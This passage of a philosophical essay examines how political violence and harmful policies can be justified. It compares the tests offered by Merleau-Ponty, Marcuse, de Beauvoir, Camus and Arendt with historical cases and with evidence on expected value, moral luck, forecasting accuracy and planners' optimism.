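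The reviewer's last objection concerns Nazi collaborators, some of whom believed that Nazism would revive Europe. If later results decide whether violence is justified, nobody could have condemned them until the war ended, and in 1940 the choice to collaborate would have been no more doubtful than the choice to resist. The reviewer thinks this is absurd, because what Nazism was already doing was sufficient reason to fight it.

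Merleau-Ponty had insisted in his preface that Hitler would still have been a scoundrel if he had won, and that resisting him would have been no less right. This is consistent if he judges Nazi violence by its direction rather than its success. The Nazis promised the permanent rule of one race, not an end to domination, and by 1940 they had shown in Poland what that meant. Anyone applying the test then could have called their violence regressive without knowing who would win. This answers the reviewer, but it means Merleau-Ponty must condemn collaborators for what they could have known in 1940, not for how the war turned out. How far luck with results should affect blame is a separate problem, which philosophers call moral luck.

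The defence also works better for condemning violence than for approving it, because people who announce that they intend to dominate others usually mean it, while people who promise to liberate them may not. In 1940, nobody could have judged the direction of a liberating movement from its programme alone.

### Merleau-Ponty's retreat

Merleau-Ponty abandoned his waiting position within a few years. In January 1950 he and Jean-Paul Sartre, his co-editor at *Les Temps modernes*, published an editorial about the Soviet labour camps. They wrote that there is no socialism when one citizen in twenty is in a camp. This was a rare case in which he gave a numerical criterion, and the Soviet Union failed it. After the Korean War broke out that summer, he stopped hoping that Soviet policy was fundamentally defensive. Migasinski (2018) describes his later political writing as moving from sympathy for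 communism to criticism of it.

In *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955), Merleau-Ponty criticised his own 1947 argument that Marxism remained true as a criticism of capitalism even though no existing regime put it into practice. He now thought this argument protected the theory from events, which is close to saying that no observation could have counted against his earlier view. If the working class held power nowhere, and its supposed representatives ruled over it wherever they won, he argued, a philosopher could not keep using workers' power as the standard for judging every other society.

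Merleau-Ponty also offered a reason why revolutionary violence doesn't bring about its own end. While revolutionaries are fighting an old regime, they express real grievances and let people question everything. Once they govern, they have an order of their own to protect, and anyone who questions it becomes an enemy. He therefore thought revolutions are true as movements and false as regimes. He recommended a left independent of the Communists that worked through parliament, which he valued as the one known institution that guarantees at least some opposition and some truth. He kept his complaints against liberal societies but gave up the belief that a party could use dictatorship to reach a society without domination. His reason was largely Dewey's, that people should look at what a method actually produces.

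### Marcuse's historical calculus

Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, tried to use calculation to judge more definitely whether violence is progressive or regressive. His essay *Ethics and Revolution* (1966), first given as a lecture in 1964, asks whether a revolution that overthrows a lawful government in order to change both society and the state can be ethically right and not just politically successful. To decide this, he proposes a "historical calculus", which compares the chances for human freedom and happiness in the existing society with those in the future one.

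Marcuse counts the people the existing society sacrifices, including those who die defending it in war and those it wears out or kills in peacetime. He also compares how well it meets people's needs with how well its wealth and knowledge would allow it to. A rich country that lets people starve therefore does worse than a poor country that can't feed them. For the revolution, he asks whether its programme shows a real technical, material and mental possibility of reducing the number of victims. He admits that this calculation is inhuman, but replies that history is inhuman in the same way and that refusing to count doesn't save anyone.

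An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose an existing regime causes 20,000 avoidable deaths a year through hunger, forced labour and repression. The revolutionaries expect a civil war that will kill 300,000 people, after which their government will cause only 5,000 avoidable deaths a year. They would then save 15,000 lives a year, so it would take twenty years to save as many people as the war killed (300,000 ÷ 15,000). A critic and a supporter who accept all these figures can still disagree because they count deaths over different periods. The critic looks ten years ahead and finds 150,000 more deaths with the revolution than without it, while the supporter looks forty years ahead and finds 300,000 fewer.

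The result depends just as much on what would have happened without the revolution. If strikes would have forced the old regime to reform and cut the deaths it caused to 10,000 a year, the revolution saves only 5,000 lives a year, and it takes sixty years to save as many people as the war killed. Marcuse is right that the existing order has victims whom most people don't count, but revolutionaries shouldn't assume that it would have gone on killing at the same rate forever.

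Marcuse concedes that the full historical effect of a revolution becomes clear only afterward, but he thinks people can show beforehand, with reasonable probability, whether it will increase or reduce freedom. His examples are the French Revolution of 1789, whose supporters could show that it offered a better chance of freedom than the old monarchy did, and fascism, whose opponents showed long beforehand that it would restrict freedom.

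The fascist example is convincing because fascists announced what they meant to do. The French example is much less convincing. In 1790 the British politician Edmund Burke predicted that the revolution would end with a popular general as master of the country, and nine years later Napoleon took power. The revolutionary courts sentenced some 17,000 people to death in 1793 and 1794, and the wars that followed killed millions. Marcuse could reply that France still ended up with more equal laws and, eventually, a democracy. Even if so, someone doing the calculation in 1789 would have had to forecast the courts, the wars and the democracy, and explain why the revolution deserved credit for a republic that became secure only in the 1870s.

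Marcuse also set a limit that holds whatever the result of the calculation. He held that no revolutionary situation can justify arbitrary violence, cruelty or indiscriminate terror, because they negate the end the revolution is for. The end must already be at work in the means. This would have excluded the Moscow trials, and it resembles Trotsky's rule that some methods can't lead to liberation. People can also apply Marcuse's rule to an act on the day it happens. Camus and Beauvoir had by then made such judgements central to their thinking about violence.

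### Did Soviet industry need the violence?

People have defended the Soviet case with this kind of calculation. *How Can We "Reconcile" Communist and Nazi Legacies?* quotes the American novelist Upton Sinclair, who wrote in 1938 that driving the rich peasants off the land had killed perhaps a million people, or perhaps five million. He urged readers to think about the "millions it might have cost if the changes had not been made", but gave no reason to think those other millions would have died. Estimates of the deaths from collectivisation and the famine that followed run from about five million to the 10 million that Gorton gives. The usual defence is that collectivisation paid for factories, which later made people richer and armed the country against Hitler.

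Economists have since tried to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski, in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), modelled an economy with two sectors, farming and everything else. They used records from 1885 to 1913 to work out how productive each sector was and how much barriers kept workers and capital from moving to where they would produce more. They then projected the tsarist pattern beyond 1928 and compared it with the Soviet economy.

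Their answer depends on the period. Between 1928 and 1940 Stalin's policies made people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption. After 1941 people gain 16 per cent in the model, mainly because the barriers had fallen by the late 1930s. For a typical person born in 1928 the two nearly cancel out, leaving a loss of 1 per cent. None of these figures includes the suffering caused by terror and repression. Defenders and critics can therefore each support their view by choosing which years to count, but over a whole lifetime the policies brought the Soviet people no economic gain to weigh against the deaths.

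The economic historian Robert Allen is much more favourable to Soviet planning. In *Farm to Factory* (2003) he argued that tsarist growth had depended on wheat exports and could not have lasted, so a capitalist Russia would probably have stayed poor. By his estimates, the five-year plans made the Soviet Union one of the most successful developing economies of the century, and living standards rose in the 1930s, especially for peasants who moved to the cities. He attributed these gains to heavy investment in industry and to planners who let factories hire workers even when a private owner would have found it unprofitable.

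Allen also simulated a Soviet Union that kept the peasant farms and grain markets of the 1920s but built the same kinds of factories. Its economy grew almost as fast as the real one. Collectivisation had added little to growth, partly because peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. By the mid-1930s the country had about half as many horses as in 1928, so factories had to build tractors to replace them.

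The two studies differ mainly in their baselines. Stalin's planned economy gained its people a good deal if tsarist growth would have stopped, but little or nothing if it would have continued. Cheremukhin and his colleagues also doubt Allen's explanation, because in a later version of their work (2017) they found no evidence that a coordinated push of investment was a major cause of Soviet growth. Both baselines are guesses about how the tsarist economy would have developed, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact percentages.

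But Allen's work does not help a defender of the violence. His is the most favourable serious account of Soviet industrialisation, yet even on his account the country could have built nearly all the industry without collectivisation, which killed millions. Sinclair had treated collectivisation and industrialisation as a single change that one must accept or reject whole. Once Allen separated them, most of the benefit could be traced to industrialisation and most of the deaths to collectivisation.

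A defender may reply that consumption is the wrong measure because the country had to be able to survive an invasion. This is a fair objection, since the tank factories of the Urals were not built to raise consumption. But Allen's alternative economy has factories too, and the country might have fought better in 1941 if it had not starved its peasants and shot many of its experienced officers. The defender would also have to explain why survival became the measure after the war, even though the plans had promised prosperity as well.

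### The two tests and the three faults

Merleau-Ponty's general premises, as he admits, support a government and its opponents equally. His four signs can distinguish between them, because a movement that gives workers more power and one that gives them less can't both be moving in the right direction. Marcuse's calculus can also distinguish between them if both sides use the same figures. Marcuse sometimes writes as if the existing order's victims were known and the revolution's were only a possibility, which would bias the comparison towards revolt. A government could bias it the other way by counting the deaths in a civil war but not the deaths in its mines.

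Observation could refute either man's judgement, but only if he says when to look. By 1947 Merleau-Ponty had seen that all four signs were unfavourable and still called the question open, so in practice he didn't treat the evidence as decisive until the camps left him no choice. Marcuse's claims about an existing society can be checked straight away, since there are records of hunger and deaths in war, but his claim about the new society can't be checked until the revolutionaries have killed people to create it. As with the rural hospitals, promises of early results would help, such as free elections by the third year or the closing of the political prisons by the fifth.

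The main weakness of both tests is that neither philosopher fully specifies how to measure the results or sets a date for judging them. Merleau-Ponty says what to look for but not how much is enough, so someone else could count a small rise in workers' wages as a step towards workers' power. Marcuse doesn't say how many years to count or how to compare a death with a loss of freedom, so the revolutionaries can decide both after they win. In Russia the same party carried out the violence, kept the records and decided which results the public could read. When the census of January 1937 found millions fewer people than the government had announced, Stalin suppressed the results and had several of the statisticians shot.

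## Tests that look at the present act

Simone de Beauvoir, Albert Camus and Hannah Arendt did not rule out all violence, but each proposed a test that people can apply to a violent act while it is happening. De Beauvoir and Camus had lived in Paris under the German occupation, and Arendt, a Jewish political theorist, had fled Germany in 1933. People who judge violence by its results instead have to depend on whoever keeps the records. Stalin could suppress a census, but the families of the people he arrested already knew what his police were doing.

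### De Beauvoir: the end must be present in the means

In *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), the philosopher and novelist Simone de Beauvoir distinguishes two things that people call the future. One continues what they are doing now, as when a worker helps to found a union that will outlive her. The other is a final state of happiness or justice that will end all conflict. She saw, as Berlin later did, that any number of victims looks small beside an unlimited benefit.

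She doesn't think such a state will ever arrive, because people's projects will always clash. A party that promises to behave morally once the struggle is over is therefore promising something it will never have to do. For readers who doubt this, she adds Herzen's point that the remote future is at least uncertain, and could bring barbarism or a frozen planet as easily as paradise. She also finds the tyrant's reasoning mistaken, because if each individual counts for nothing, then so does the collective they make up, and there is nothing worth sacrificing them to.

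De Beauvoir concludes that the end justifies the means "only if it remains present". By this rule, people who use force for the sake of freedom may not use methods that destroy that freedom. She thought Britain was breaking the rule in Greece and Palestine, where it oppressed people to defend democracy against the Russian threat.

De Beauvoir applies the rule to a novel by John Dos Passos in which an American court has condemned several miners to death after a strike. Their friends can go through official channels, which have an excellent chance of saving them, or the Communist Party can run a noisy campaign, which will bring it publicity but make the court refuse to yield. She says the hero is right to choose the miners' lives. The party's gain would be small and its link to any revolution doubtful, and the party would be deceiving the miners by pretending to try to save them.

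She contrasts this with John Steinbeck's *In Dubious Battle*, in which a Communist organiser starts a harmful strike that will probably fail. She approves because the strikers discover their solidarity during the strike and so gain part of what they want even if they lose. The example is awkward because Steinbeck's organisers manipulate the strikers and use a dead comrade's body to stir up the crowd, which is close to the deception she condemns in the miners' case.

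### Why she still allows violence

De Beauvoir thinks oppressors rarely give up their position voluntarily, so their opponents will have to use force, and some of the people they kill will be innocent. She describes a sixteen-year-old Nazi who died shouting "Heil Hitler!" as a misled boy, and thinks it would have been better to re-educate him if the war had left time for it. But she also thinks "any abstention is complicity", so people can't avoid guilt by refusing to take part.

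She says that anyone who uses violence must estimate the chance that it will work, make sure that it does less harm than it prevents, and not decide hastily. He must also say which actual people will benefit, since politicians like to hide behind words such as Nation or Economy. While the violence lasts, he must keep asking whether the sacrifices are defeating their purpose. Few rulers do this willingly, so she wants an opposition that shares the movement's goal but challenges its methods.

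Two of de Beauvoir's verdicts show how hard the rule is to apply. She thinks it reasonable to kill a man who may be innocent if sparing him risks the deaths of ten innocent people. Yet she condemns a French magistrate who handed over a Communist to save ten hostages, although the numbers are the same. A defender could say that the suspect may himself be the source of the danger, whereas the magistrate was dealing with an occupier whom the Resistance rejected unconditionally. That difference is real, but nobody could derive both verdicts from the rule alone. De Beauvoir acknowledges this when she says that ethics can offer methods but no recipes.

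Her treatment of the Soviet Union is a more serious problem. She calls lynching an absolute evil, but says that suppressing a hundred members of an opposition may have a reason, because it may preserve a regime that is improving many people's lives. She does reject the automatic defence of Soviet crimes, and asks how much the Moscow trials had really improved the chances of victory. But the means in this case deny those hundred people their freedom. She lets the cause change the verdict, so her test again depends on future results that nobody can yet check.

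### Camus: risk yourself, not others

In 1946 Camus, a novelist from French Algeria, published a series of articles called *Neither Victims nor Executioners* in *Combat*, the Resistance newspaper he had edited. He wrote that he did not expect a world without murder, only one in which murder was not legitimate. In a chapter of the same name, the critic John Foley argues that this refusal to justify violence philosophically set Camus apart from other left-wing writers of the time.

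In *The Rebel*, Camus (1951) starts with a slave who suddenly refuses an order. By refusing, the slave claims that there is a limit his master may not cross, and he claims it for every human being. If he then kills his master, he crosses the limit he rebelled to defend, but if he never resists, the master goes on crossing it. Camus therefore calls murder both necessary and inexcusable. He accuses respectable people of condemning direct violence while accepting the slower violence in their own society, and revolutionaries of excusing one murder after another in the name of history. *Camus and Political Violence* (2018) identifies *Humanism and Terror* as the kind of argument Camus had in mind.

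Camus argues against the revolutionaries that only an observer outside the world could see history as a whole. Every political undertaking is therefore a gamble, and a gamble can't excuse unlimited killing. As he puts it, "He who does not know everything cannot kill everything." This is a good reply to someone who appeals to the final goal of history. It is weaker against a resister who wants to blow up a bridge before a troop train crosses it, because he needs to know only when the train will arrive.

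Near the end of *The Rebel*, Camus says that people who believe their end is absolute and certain may go as far as sacrificing others, but when the end is uncertain, "only oneself can be sacrificed". He holds that the means must justify the end. A rebel may still kill where violence is unavoidable, but must take personal responsibility for it, run an immediate risk, and fight for institutions that limit violence. Camus adds that a revolution isn't worth dying for unless it abolishes the death penalty at once.

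Camus's model is Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian Socialist Revolutionary who waited in Moscow in February 1905 to throw a bomb at Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle. Kaliayev saw children in the carriage and let it pass. Two days later he killed the duke. He wanted no mercy and was hanged that May. Camus thought Kaliayev showed his belief that human lives have equal value by giving his own for the one he took. Kaliayev's comrade Boris Savinkov opposed killing an admiral on an express train because the explosion might hit strangers.

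In Camus's play *The Just Assassins* (1949), the terrorist Stepan objects that thousands of Russian children will go on starving for years because his comrade Kaliayev spared two. Kaliayev answers that he will not strike living people for the sake of a distant city he isn't sure of. Stepan's objection also fails as a causal claim, because nothing suggests that killing the two children would have fed anyone. Sparing them delayed the assassination by two days, and the monarchy outlived the duke by twelve years.

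But the bomb that killed the duke also fatally wounded his coachman, Andrei Rudinkin. Kaliayev had taken two lives and had only one to give, so his death could not make up for both, even by Camus's standard of a life for a life. An assassin's death also does nothing for the victim, who never agreed to the exchange.

An assassin's willingness to die also does little to show whether his cause is good. Camus mentions Charlotte Corday, who stabbed the revolutionary Jean-Paul Marat in 1793, went to the guillotine, and denied being a murderer. A revolutionary and an enemy of the revolution could each kill the other's leader and accept execution, so this condition would justify opposite acts equally well. Only Camus's demand that rebels fight for institutions that limit violence could distinguish them, and applying it means examining their programmes as well as their conduct.

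### The reply from Sartre's circle

Sartre had once admired Camus. *Camus and Sartre* (2008) quotes a *Vogue* article in which Sartre said Camus's work promised a new French literature, "hard but without useless violence". But in May 1952, *Les Temps modernes* published a hostile review of *The Rebel* by the philosopher Francis Jeanson. Camus addressed his reply to Sartre as editor, and Sartre's answer in August ended their friendship.

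Jeanson and Sartre accused Camus of judging history from outside it. They argued that he had explained revolutions by philosophers' ideas and neglected hunger and exploitation, and that the limits he set left the oppressed with no effective way to fight. De Beauvoir had expressed the same worry five years earlier in her remark about abstention.

Camus anticipated part of this in the book. He says that a rebel who stops defending human dignity surrenders to oppression, and that absolute non-violence helps keep slavery going. He also says that limited action is effective, and credits revolutionary trade unions with bringing workers from a sixteen-hour day to a forty-hour week. This is a fair answer for France, where workers could vote and strike, but it is less convincing for colonies, where the authorities could ban a movement and jail its leaders.

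Algeria, where Camus was born, became the hardest case. In January 1956, while Algerian nationalists were fighting the French army, he went to Algiers and asked both sides to spare civilians. Neither did, and the war lasted until 1962. Sartre supported the nationalists, and wrote in his 1961 preface to *The Wretched of the Earth*, by the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, that shooting a European leaves behind a dead man and a free man.

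Sartre's circle was right that a limit on violence can harm the people whom breaking it would have freed sooner. But this argument requires evidence that breaking the limit would free them sooner. Violence may well have helped Algeria win independence. That doesn't show that bombing cafés, which Camus's rule forbids, achieved anything that attacking soldiers would not have. Sartre avoids this question in his sentence about the dead European. If the killing is itself the liberation, it succeeds whoever the victim was and whoever wins the war, so no result could count against it.

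### Arendt: the further the end, the weaker the case

Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, quotes that sentence of Sartre's and says Marx could never have written it, because Marx thought human beings create themselves through labour. Her own argument starts from the difference between making a thing and acting among other people. A carpenter can predict the table he will produce, but nobody can reliably predict the result of a political act, because other people will respond in their own ways. The means therefore usually matter more to the future world than the goal does, and luck makes the outcome of violence even less predictable.

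She is impatient with experts who claim to know better. Predictions, she says, only extend what is already happening and hold only if nobody does anything unexpected. She complains that military strategists introduce a guess as a hypothesis and treat it as a fact a few paragraphs later.

Arendt also distinguishes power, which arises when people act together, from violence, which depends on implements such as guns. People who hold power can claim legitimacy by appealing to the agreement that brought them together, but violence can be justified only by a future end. Violence, Arendt writes, "can be justifiable, but it never will be legitimate", and its justification becomes less plausible the further away the end is. Hardly anyone objects to violence in self-defence, because the danger is present and the end immediate.

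By this reasoning, a general who seizes a country can't earn the right to rule it by building good roads, and a resister who was right to shoot a tyrant doesn't become the rightful president by doing so. Stonebridge writes in her introduction to *On Violence* that violence can crush political power but can't produce it. Richard Bernstein, in *Violence*, describes a contrasting case in which the Danes refused to help the Nazis round up Denmark's Jews, warned the Jews, and took them to Sweden in fishing boats. Bernstein also notes that Arendt never tried to specify when killing is justified. At most, her remarks imply that the longer people must wait for a benefit, the less they should accept it as an excuse for violence.

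### Is it distance or uncertainty?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's government said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Those weapons were still years away, so under Arendt's rule the raid was much harder to justify than shooting down a bomber on its way to Tel Aviv. The government replied that its last good chance to prevent them would end within months, when the reactor started running, because bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

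If engineers knew for certain that a hillside would collapse on a town in thirty years, and could prevent it only by seizing and draining a farm this month, the delay would hardly weaken their case. A rumour of an attack in the next minute, however, wouldn't justify shooting a stranger. These examples suggest that distance in time usually matters because it makes forecasts worse and gives people time to find a less harmful alternative. A woman being attacked in an alley can't send inspectors or negotiate. Israel could have tried both, though its leaders doubted that either would work.

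Delay also gives other people time to react. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. If she is right, Iraq's response was the kind that Arendt thought planners leave out.

Even if a benefit's distance in time is only a proxy for uncertainty and untried alternatives, it is still a useful warning sign. A minister who wants a war can raise his private estimate of the threat overnight, and outsiders will struggle to prove him wrong. He will find it harder to pass off a weapon that doesn't exist yet as an immediate danger. Whether a benefit should count for less merely because it comes later is a separate question, which arises when people put numbers on harms and benefits.

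### Nantes, October 1941

The three tests give different answers about the killing of Karl Hotz, the German commander in Nantes. A young Communist, Gilbert Brustlein, shot him on 20 October 1941. Two days later the Germans shot 48 hostages in reprisal. Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French from London, then told resisters by radio to stop killing Germans for now. He said the enemy could too easily massacre defenseless people, but the Communists continued the killings.

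Discussing attacks of this kind, de Beauvoir says that killing three officers was, in one sense, not worth the burning of a French village. But the Resistance wanted to make collaboration impossible, and the reprisals were part of that plan because they divided the French from the occupiers. She concludes that the situation as a whole can justify attacks that achieve nothing individually. This is hard to reconcile with her own rule, because the hostages had no say in a plan that used their deaths. The miners she wanted to save would have died for a party's plan in much the same way.

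Brustlein met Camus's rule in one respect, since he aimed at an officer and put himself at immediate risk. A resister could perhaps attack despite the danger of reprisals, because the Germans chose to shoot the hostages and were responsible for it. But he could not count the reprisals as a benefit, because he would then be sacrificing other people for an effect on French opinion that might never come.

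By Arendt's test, killing Hotz in 1941 had a weak justification, because it stopped no arrests that week and a change in French opinion might take years to weaken the occupation. Resistance had a much stronger justification in June 1944, when resisters who cut railway lines delayed German troops on their way to Normandy. This conclusion is close to de Gaulle's view that the time for killing Germans would come later.

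Of the three tests, Camus's gives someone defending a harmful act the least room to choose a convenient measure or date. Witnesses can say on the same day whether there were children in the carriage and whether the assassin exposed himself to arrest. But under this rule, some people will remain oppressed because nobody could free them without endangering bystanders. The rule is also harder to apply to administrators than to assassins. The planners who want to close the rural hospitals run no risk themselves, and offering to die would not help any patient. Taken literally, the rule forbids their programme, but it also forbids quarantine if anyone might die in confinement.

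Under Arendt's test, a defender weakens the case for a harm each time she postpones the benefit. But two soldiers shooting at each other can both plead self-defence, so the nearness of the benefit alone doesn't show which side is right. The test also counts against any slow remedy, however well founded, and Arendt doesn't say how distant a benefit can be before it no longer justifies the harm.

De Beauvoir's method can handle more cases than either, including a doomed strike and a suspected informer. It also rules out appeals to a paradise that no result could disprove. But it leaves the judgement to the people who use the violence. Because they decide what their act means, they can excuse in their own party what they condemn in another. Her demand for an opposition inside the movement partly remedies this, since an outsider can check at any time whether the movement's critics are speaking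 freely or are in prison.

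## Weighing a likely harm against an uncertain benefit

De Beauvoir said that anyone who uses violence should estimate its chance of working, but she gave no rule for comparing a likely harm with a doubtful benefit. The usual rule is to compare expected values. The planners who want to close the rural hospitals would multiply the 1,000 lives they hope to save by the probability of saving them, then compare the result with the 100 deaths they expect. On a rival view, an act is right or wrong depending on its actual results, however improbable they were beforehand.

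### Jackson's doctor

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Frank Jackson (1991) invented a case in which the two views conflict. A doctor, Jill, is treating a man with a skin complaint and can choose from three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't find out which is which.

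Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −100. Drug A gives partial relief, so its expected value is 8. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient and the other would be fatal. Each is equally likely to be the cure, so each has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −100) = −45. Jill should obviously prescribe A. But if the right act is the one with the best actual results, prescribing A is certainly wrong, because the curative drug would do better.

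Compared with drug A, drug B would gain Jill 2 points if it were the cure and lose her 108 if it were not, so she should prefer B only if she is more than 98 per cent sure that it is the cure (10p − 100(1 − p) exceeds 8 only when p is above 108/110). A reformer who compares only the best outcome of each policy overlooks the possible loss that Jill takes into account.

Someone who judges by actual results can reply that he is explaining what makes an act right, not telling Jill how to choose. That leaves her without advice, which is one reason some utilitarians turned to expected value. Fred Feldman, who retells Jackson's case, doubts that using expected value makes their theory any more practical. A full calculation would require listing every available act and every possible result, with a value and a probability for each. Nobody can draw up such a list, but Jill can choose without one,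 because even if death counted as only −20, drug B would have an expected value of −5 and she would still choose A.

### Can success justify an act afterwards?

Merleau-Ponty's claim that a politician has no right to be mistaken raises the problem of moral luck, which the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel examined in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives the example of two careful drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, though he was no more careless than the other.

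Williams's main example is a partly fictional version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams wrote that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*). But he distinguished between kinds of failure. Only bad paintings would show that Gauguin was wrong to think he could paint. A hand injury on the voyage would have ended his project without showing that.

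This claim is mainly about whether a choice was rational. Williams says so in a passage that The Information Philosopher reprints, and adds that he will say little about morality until the end. He also allowed that a successful Gauguin might have no justification to offer the family he abandoned. A politician who points to his success may similarly have no justification to offer the people who were harmed to achieve it.

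Nagel applied the idea to politics. He wrote that if the American Revolution had failed and led to harsher British rule, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for their compatriots' suffering. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon after taking the Sudetenland, Neville Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs at Munich in 1938, but people would not remember the betrayal as a moral catastrophe. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Nagel's remark that "one can say in advance how the moral verdict will depend on the results".

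That remark may be true of blame, but it doesn't help anyone decide. Before Gauguin leaves, he knows that great paintings would justify going and that a happy family might justify staying. A minister who says that history will vindicate him is in the same position. He is predicting a favourable verdict, so his listeners still need to estimate how likely it is.

Results are more useful as evidence about the people who made the forecasts. One failure proves little, since a programme with a 90 per cent chance of success fails one time in ten. But if a ministry gave ten separate programmes a 90 per cent chance each and only three worked, there would be little reason to trust its next estimate of 90 per cent. If the ministry's estimates were right, the chance of three or fewer successes would be about one in 110,000.

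### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability of the benefit at which the expected benefit equals the harm. Suppose the hospital programme saves either all 1,000 people or nobody. If it works with probability p, it saves 1,000p people on average, which equals the 100 deaths when p is 0.10. On these figures, the planners need more than a 10% chance of success.

They also need the programme to last. A new government might cancel it, or the money might run out. Suppose the programme would save 50 people a year in years 6 to 25, but has a 5 per cent chance each year of ending for good. It then has a 74 per cent chance of still running in year 6 (0.95⁶) and a 28 per cent chance in year 25 (0.95²⁵). Adding up all twenty years gives

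50 × (0.95⁶ + 0.95⁷ + … + 0.95²⁵) ≈ 472 lives.

The break-even probability rises to 100/472, or about 0.21, if all 100 deaths are counted. An early cancellation would also prevent some of those deaths, and allowing for that lowers the figure to about 0.18.

The comparison must also leave out the 900 lives that moving only the planned surgery might save, so closing the hospitals saves at most 100 more people and causes 100 deaths. If both plans depend on the same uncertain assumption about surgeons' skill, the closures could break even only if that assumption were certain to be true.

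In this calculation, later lives count for less because the programme may not survive to save them. Economists often also discount future benefits simply because they come later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments for this reason is ethically indefensible. The effect over long periods supports him. At 5 per cent a year, one death today would count for as much as about 39 billion deaths in five hundred years, several times the number of people now alive. Someone who wants to discount lives should therefore name the risk that justifies it, such as the programme being cancelled, and estimate that risk separately.

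### How good are the forecasts?

A break-even probability is useful only if the planners can tell whether the real probability is above it. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed the predictions of 284 political experts over twenty years. His main finding, as he summarised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, was that when experts were 90 per cent sure something would happen, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. An error of that size wouldn't undermine the case for the hospital programme, which needs a probability of only 21 per cent, but it would matter far more to Jill, who needs 98 per cent.

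Most of those forecasts looked no more than five years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated which countries' borders would change.

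Each forecast's error is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecast has an error of 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average error grew from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at twenty-five, and the non-specialists' from 0.03 to 0.08. The specialists had given an average 25-year probability of 72 per cent to the countries that did declare nuclear weapons and 9 per cent to those that didn't. On borders, the error grew from 0.06 to 0.15, and the specialists did no better than the non-specialists.

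Some people can forecast some things twenty-five years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small, that they chose questions about things that change slowly, and that the period was fairly quiet. Most of the correct forecasts were that nothing would happen. A planner who promises a benefit, by contrast, is predicting a change that she wants.

The forecasters also had trouble with accumulating risks. If an event has the same chance f each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 5 per cent annual risk of cancellation therefore becomes a 72 per cent risk over twenty-five years. Assuming a constant annual risk, most people who gave a probability of 10 per cent or more for the first five years raised it too little for the longer periods. Planners who make the same mistake will underestimate the risk that their programme will be cancelled.

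Open Philanthropy found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess. A party's promise of "abundance" is a forecast with the same problem.

### Promises about public projects

The record of public works is closer to the hospital case, because planners promise a benefit to get permission to build. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 projects from 104 countries, completed or under way between 1927 and 2013. It compares the costs and benefits that planners forecast when the decision to build was made with the actual ones. It has cost figures for 1,603 projects and benefit figures for 786, of which 532 were roads.

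Costs were on average about 39 per cent above forecast. Benefits were 94 per cent of forecast on a weighted average, or 83 per cent if each of the eight types of project counts equally. Roads delivered 96 per cent of the forecast benefit but railways only 66 per cent, meaning a third of the expected passengers did not use them.

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the type of project. For roads, dividing their average ratio of actual to estimated costs (1.24) by the same ratio for benefits (0.96) gives an overstatement of about 29 per cent. The same calculation for railways gives 112 per cent. Dividing averages is only a rough guide, but the result for roads suggests that 50 per cent is too high as a minimum.

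They measured benefits mainly in the first year of operation, when demand may still be growing. But in most of the cases with later figures, demand never caught up with the forecast. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45 per cent of the train passengers forecast for its first year. This is a good reason to distrust the dam authority's request for twenty years after it missed its ten-year target.

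The economist Albert Hirschman suggested another defence, that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so that unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs. In about 80 per cent of the projects, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. They did for Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 per cent more than planned and brought 90 per cent more benefit.

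The sample has a bias that Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge. Even if every planner forecasts honestly, some forecasts will be too optimistic by chance. Governments will tend to pick the projects with those forecasts because they look best on paper, so the finished projects disappoint. Anyone judging a proposed harm faces the same problem, because most of the proposals they see have survived a similar selection. A disappointing project may still be worth building, though, since a railway can carry a third fewer passengers than promised and still bring benefits that exceed its cost.

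Nobody knows whether hospital planners are as overoptimistic as railway planners. If they are, the programme would cause 140 deaths instead of 100 and deliver 66 per cent of the promised benefit.

| Assumption | Deaths caused | Lives saved if it works | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planners' own figures | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 5% yearly risk of cancellation | 100 | 472 | 0.21 |
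| Errors as large as for railways | 140 | 660 | 0.21 |
| Both | 140 | 311 | 0.45 |

The chance of success the planners need to justify the merger has risen from one in ten to nearly even. They could avoid much of the guesswork by starting with the results of earlier hospital mergers and then explaining why theirs should do better or worse.

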